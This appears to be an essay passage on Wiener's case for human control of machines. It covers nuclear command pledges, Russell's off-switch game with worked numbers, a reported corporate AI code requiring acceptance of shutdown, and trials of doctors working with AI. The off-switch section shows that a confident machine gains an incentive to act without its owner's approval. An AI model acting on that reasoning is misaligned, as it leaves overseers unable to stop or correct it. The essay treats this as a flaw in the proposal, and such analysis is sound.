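Weizenbaum's position is stronger for courts than for medical scans. Courts owe defendants a hearing by someone who can answer for the sentence, so whether the decision is just depends partly on who makes it. A patient with a tumour mostly needs the right diagnosis. People can also stay responsible for a task without doing it themselves. For example, the Air Force officers who chose to install the F-16 system have to answer for it if it fails.

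### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to reserving a decision for humans by right in the case that worried Wiener most, the use of nuclear weapons. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House reported that both had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The following month, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader pledge in 2022, which covered the actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision.

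These commitments are weak. The Lima statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check whether either side keeps to it. Biden left office two months later, and the statement does not bind his successors. Russia joined neither the Lima statement nor the 2022 pledge. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

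The Lima wording also covers only the final decision. A president might have a few minutes to respond to a warning and know only what computers have selected and summarized about the attack. The president would be like Wiener's patient with ataxia, able to act but without reliable information about what is happening. The 2022 wording comes closer to Wiener's concern because it also covers the information that leads to the decision.

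### Machines that are unsure of the purpose

Wiener assumed that designers must put the complete purpose into a machine before it starts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who quotes Wiener's 1960 warning, rejects that assumption in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, because an attempt to stop it is evidence that it has misjudged what they want.

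Russell and his colleagues worked this out mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and a version of the bottle factory illustrates their result. Suppose a machine is deciding whether to run a night shift. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the shift would gain the owner 10,000 dollars and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost the owner 12,000. If the machine runs the shift without asking, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 12,000, or 1,200 dollars. If it first proposes the shift to an owner who always knows which case is true, the owner will allow the good shift and stop the bad one, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 10,000, or 6,000 dollars. A machine whose objective matches the owner's will therefore ask first.

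Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases, whether or not the shift is a good one, the expected gain from asking falls to 6,000 − 10,800*e*. Asking is still better than going ahead as long as the owner is wrong less than about 44 per cent of the time. Now suppose the machine has more information and assigns a 95 per cent probability to the shift being a good one. Going ahead is then worth 8,900 dollars on average and asking is worth 9,500 − 10,100*e*, so asking is better only if the owner is wrong less than about 6 per cent of the time.

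Russell's proposal therefore handles a misstated purpose better than it protects human control. The machine defers because the owner has information it lacks, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. The proposal thus applies the reading by ability to the purpose itself. It also depends on the machine drawing the right conclusions from people's behavior, although people often act against their own interests and want different things.

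A company can instead make human control a fixed rule. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Under such a rule, the machine in the bottle factory would have to stop when told to, even if it were 95 per cent sure that the owner was wrong. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

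## Testing whether people and computers do better together

Wiener thought his advice applied even more strongly to medicine than to translation. He wrote that machines might "help pick out elements" for a doctor to use, but that they did not need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. He predicted that a "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths. He objected to the policy being permanent as well as to the doctor's absence, so his warning applies less directly to a machine that a hospital keeps retesting.

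Wiener had no figures on how well people and computers work together, because few such machines existed. Researchers can now measure how well doctors and computers diagnose, separately and together. If a doctor has to be involved anyway, researchers only need to know whether the computer improves the doctor's work. Complementarity is harder to achieve because the pair must do better than both the doctor alone and the computer alone.

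### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose a computer diagnoses 850 of 1,000 cases correctly. A doctor reviews them all and overrules the computer 100 times, correcting 40 errors and changing 60 right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 850 + 40 − 60, or 830, right. If the doctor would have gotten 750 right alone, the pair does better than the doctor but worse than the computer. The pair beats the computer only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce.

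The doctor in this example corrects 40 of the computer's 150 errors, or 27 per cent, and turns 60 of its 850 right answers into wrong ones, or 7 per cent. The doctor is almost four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but still introduces more errors than they remove, because the computer gives nearly six times as many right answers as wrong ones.

If the computer is right in a fraction *p* of cases, and the doctor corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and changes a fraction *s* of its right answers to wrong ones, the pair does better than the computer alone when *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The ratio *c*/*s* has to exceed about 5.7 when the computer is 85 per cent accurate, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. A doctor whose *c* and *s* stay the same can therefore raise accuracy at first but lower it once the computer improves.

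### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could combine tests with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

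When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. In one of the experiments, people did two different tasks with help from an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people are worse at supervising AI on tasks where it outperforms them.

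In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did better than either alone by 0.22, but with so few results, the difference could be due to chance. The 2024 analysis is therefore mostly evidence about one way to divide the work, in which the AI advises and a person can overrule it.

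Most of those experiments used older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Fewer than a tenth of these results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. More capable AI has not produced complementarity on average. Studies in which people and AI handled different parts of the work had better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those studies may also have differed in other ways.

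### Doctors with language models

Several randomized trials have tested doctors working with large language models on written cases. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave 50 doctors their usual reference sources and let half of them also use GPT-4. In a second trial, published in 2025, they asked 92 doctors to decide the next step in a patient's care, such as a test or treatment. Also in 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues tested a more structured procedure with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then wrote a summary of where the two assessments agreed and disagreed.

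| Trial | Doctors with usual sources | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, next steps | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |

Doctors using the model did not beat the model alone in any of the three trials. In the first, the model scored 92 per cent alone, but the doctors gained almost nothing from using it. The researchers had written careful instructions for the model when it worked alone, whereas the doctors had no training in using it, which may explain part of the gap. In the two later trials, the difference between doctors with the model and the model alone was small enough to be due to chance. How people use a model clearly matters, but better procedures have so far only brought doctors up to the model's level.

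Doctors can also fail to overrule a model when they should. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Every doctor could see ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for half of them the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. Real models make errors less often than this, but the trial shows that doctors don't always catch them.

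Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles. Its software runs in the background while a clinician sees the patient, and interrupts only when it detects a possible mistake. Fitts and colleagues had recommended this arrangement in 1951. In a 2025 study of almost 40,000 visits, Penda and OpenAI reported that clinicians with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The study had no group in which the software treated patients alone, so it cannot show whether clinicians and software together do better than software alone.

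A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 found the largest recent gap between doctors and a machine. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, works through a simulated case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

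Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians but reported no results for physicians working with it, or for teams of specialists, who would normally see the hardest cases. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will evaluate them independently. The study will test the system on real patients, but it still won't show how well doctors do with its help.

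Simulated cases also remove one of the doctor's possible advantages. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another 2026 study, in which an OpenAI model that received emergency patients' records reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out that the model worked from text alone, whereas doctors in a hospital can also see and hear the patient. A doctor who notices that a patient is struggling to breathe can use that information to correct the model, even without being the better diagnostician overall. This advantage will shrink if hospitals give the models cameras and microphones.

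### Dividing the cases

A hospital can also use the computer to decide which cases need more human attention. The MASAI trial tested this in breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read those with the highest risk.

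The trial recruited more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). Kohli's *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers and needed 44 per cent less screen reading. That reduction means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

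Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not enough to show a benefit. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reported a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The AI group's rate was 12 per cent lower, but the difference amounts to only about 11 women in a trial of this size and could be chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI group did no worse, and the results showed this. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

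The radiologists saved time because the software's risk score flagged the doubtful cases for closer examination, as Kay had wanted translation programs to do. The trial shows that one radiologist with software can replace two radiologists for most women. But it did not include a group in which the software read the images alone, so it does not show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the software.

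Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) looked for the best way to divide cases in an experiment with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not reliably do so, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists learned to use the predictions properly, a hospital should send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This is close to a literal reading of Wiener's sentence.

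### Losing the skill to step in

All these studies measure doctors who learned their trade without AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such results might not last. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Operators who rarely control the plant lose their skill, yet they need more skill than usual when something has gone wrong.

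Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant can hide the problem, because they still have the skills they gained by running it manually, which the next generation will lack. She recommended regular periods of manual control or practice on simulators, and concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. This investment reduces the savings that led the owner to automate.

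If the same thing happens in medicine, a doctor who relies on a computer will gradually correct fewer of its errors. In the earlier example, if the doctor corrects 20 errors instead of 40 and still changes 60 right answers to wrong ones, the pair's score drops from 830 to 810.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

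Patients and working conditions may also have changed between the two periods, since the researchers did not randomize the doctors' exposure to AI. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that doctors might have found less because they were busier. Other critics doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months. The study's figures give some support to these doubts, because even doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with the original 28.4 per cent. Loss of skill could not easily explain a lower rate with the software's help, so something else had probably changed as well.

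The evidence for rapid loss of skill in medicine is therefore weak. Bainbridge's concern about the next generation is harder to dismiss, and a study of experienced doctors cannot test it. Researchers would have to compare how doctors trained with AI from the start and doctors trained without it perform when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

### Can the computer be a team player?

Bainbridge described how automation changes the person who uses it. The title of the 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* uses a nickname for comparisons like the Fitts list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). In it, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued more broadly that giving one part of a job to a machine changes the rest of the job. The machine creates new work, and with it new human strengths and weaknesses. Like Jordan, they thought designers should ask how people and machines can work together.

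The trial with planted errors supports them. Those doctors still made the diagnosis, but their task had changed from working one out to judging one already on the screen, and they did it worse. MASAI is harder to fit into their account. The software almost replaced the second radiologist for most women, and the results were at least as good. Replacing part of a human job can evidently work, but the Swedish researchers knew that only because they followed the women for two years and measured the results of the whole arrangement.

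Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues described in 2004 what a machine would need to be a team player. The person and the machine have to commit to a shared goal and signal when they can no longer keep to it. Each has to be predictable and let the other redirect it. They also need common ground, meaning knowledge that each can rely on the other to have, and they have to repair it when it breaks down.

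Language models now meet some of these requirements far better than the machines of 2004. A doctor can ask a model for its reasons, give it new facts and tell it to reconsider. Models are still hard to predict, because they may sound equally confident when they are right and when they are wrong. Everett and colleagues tested a procedure that was meant to create common ground by setting out each disagreement, and their results are the best evidence here for designing AI as a partner. Conversation is not always necessary, however. The MASAI software gives the radiologist only a score and some marks on an image.

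Explanations might make a machine more predictable, but the evidence that they help is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but it did not report that explanations helped the pair outperform whichever of the two did better alone. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also make a doctor less likely to overrule it.

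### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in autumn 2026 reduces human supervision in stages. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments for adults without a visit to a doctor. It can only choose from approved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the plan. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards on a daily basis. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

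An earlier Utah pilot, which lets AI renew existing prescriptions, uses a similar plan. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10 per cent at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne pilot's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

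Such stages put into practice Wiener's demand that people keep reconsidering the division of work, provided that the results of each stage decide whether the next one starts. The early reviews cannot rule out a low rate of harmful prescriptions. If physicians find none among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If they find none among the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. That upper limit may be low enough for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill.

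Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. This figure does not show who was right when they disagreed, which determines whether physicians improve results by overruling the system. The company could find out by following up the patients whose prescriptions a physician changes or would have changed.

The stages also change what the physician's review can achieve. A physician who approves a prescription in advance can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. One who reviews it the same day can still tell the patient to stop using the cream. Once physicians check only a sample, they can estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but they won't see most of them.
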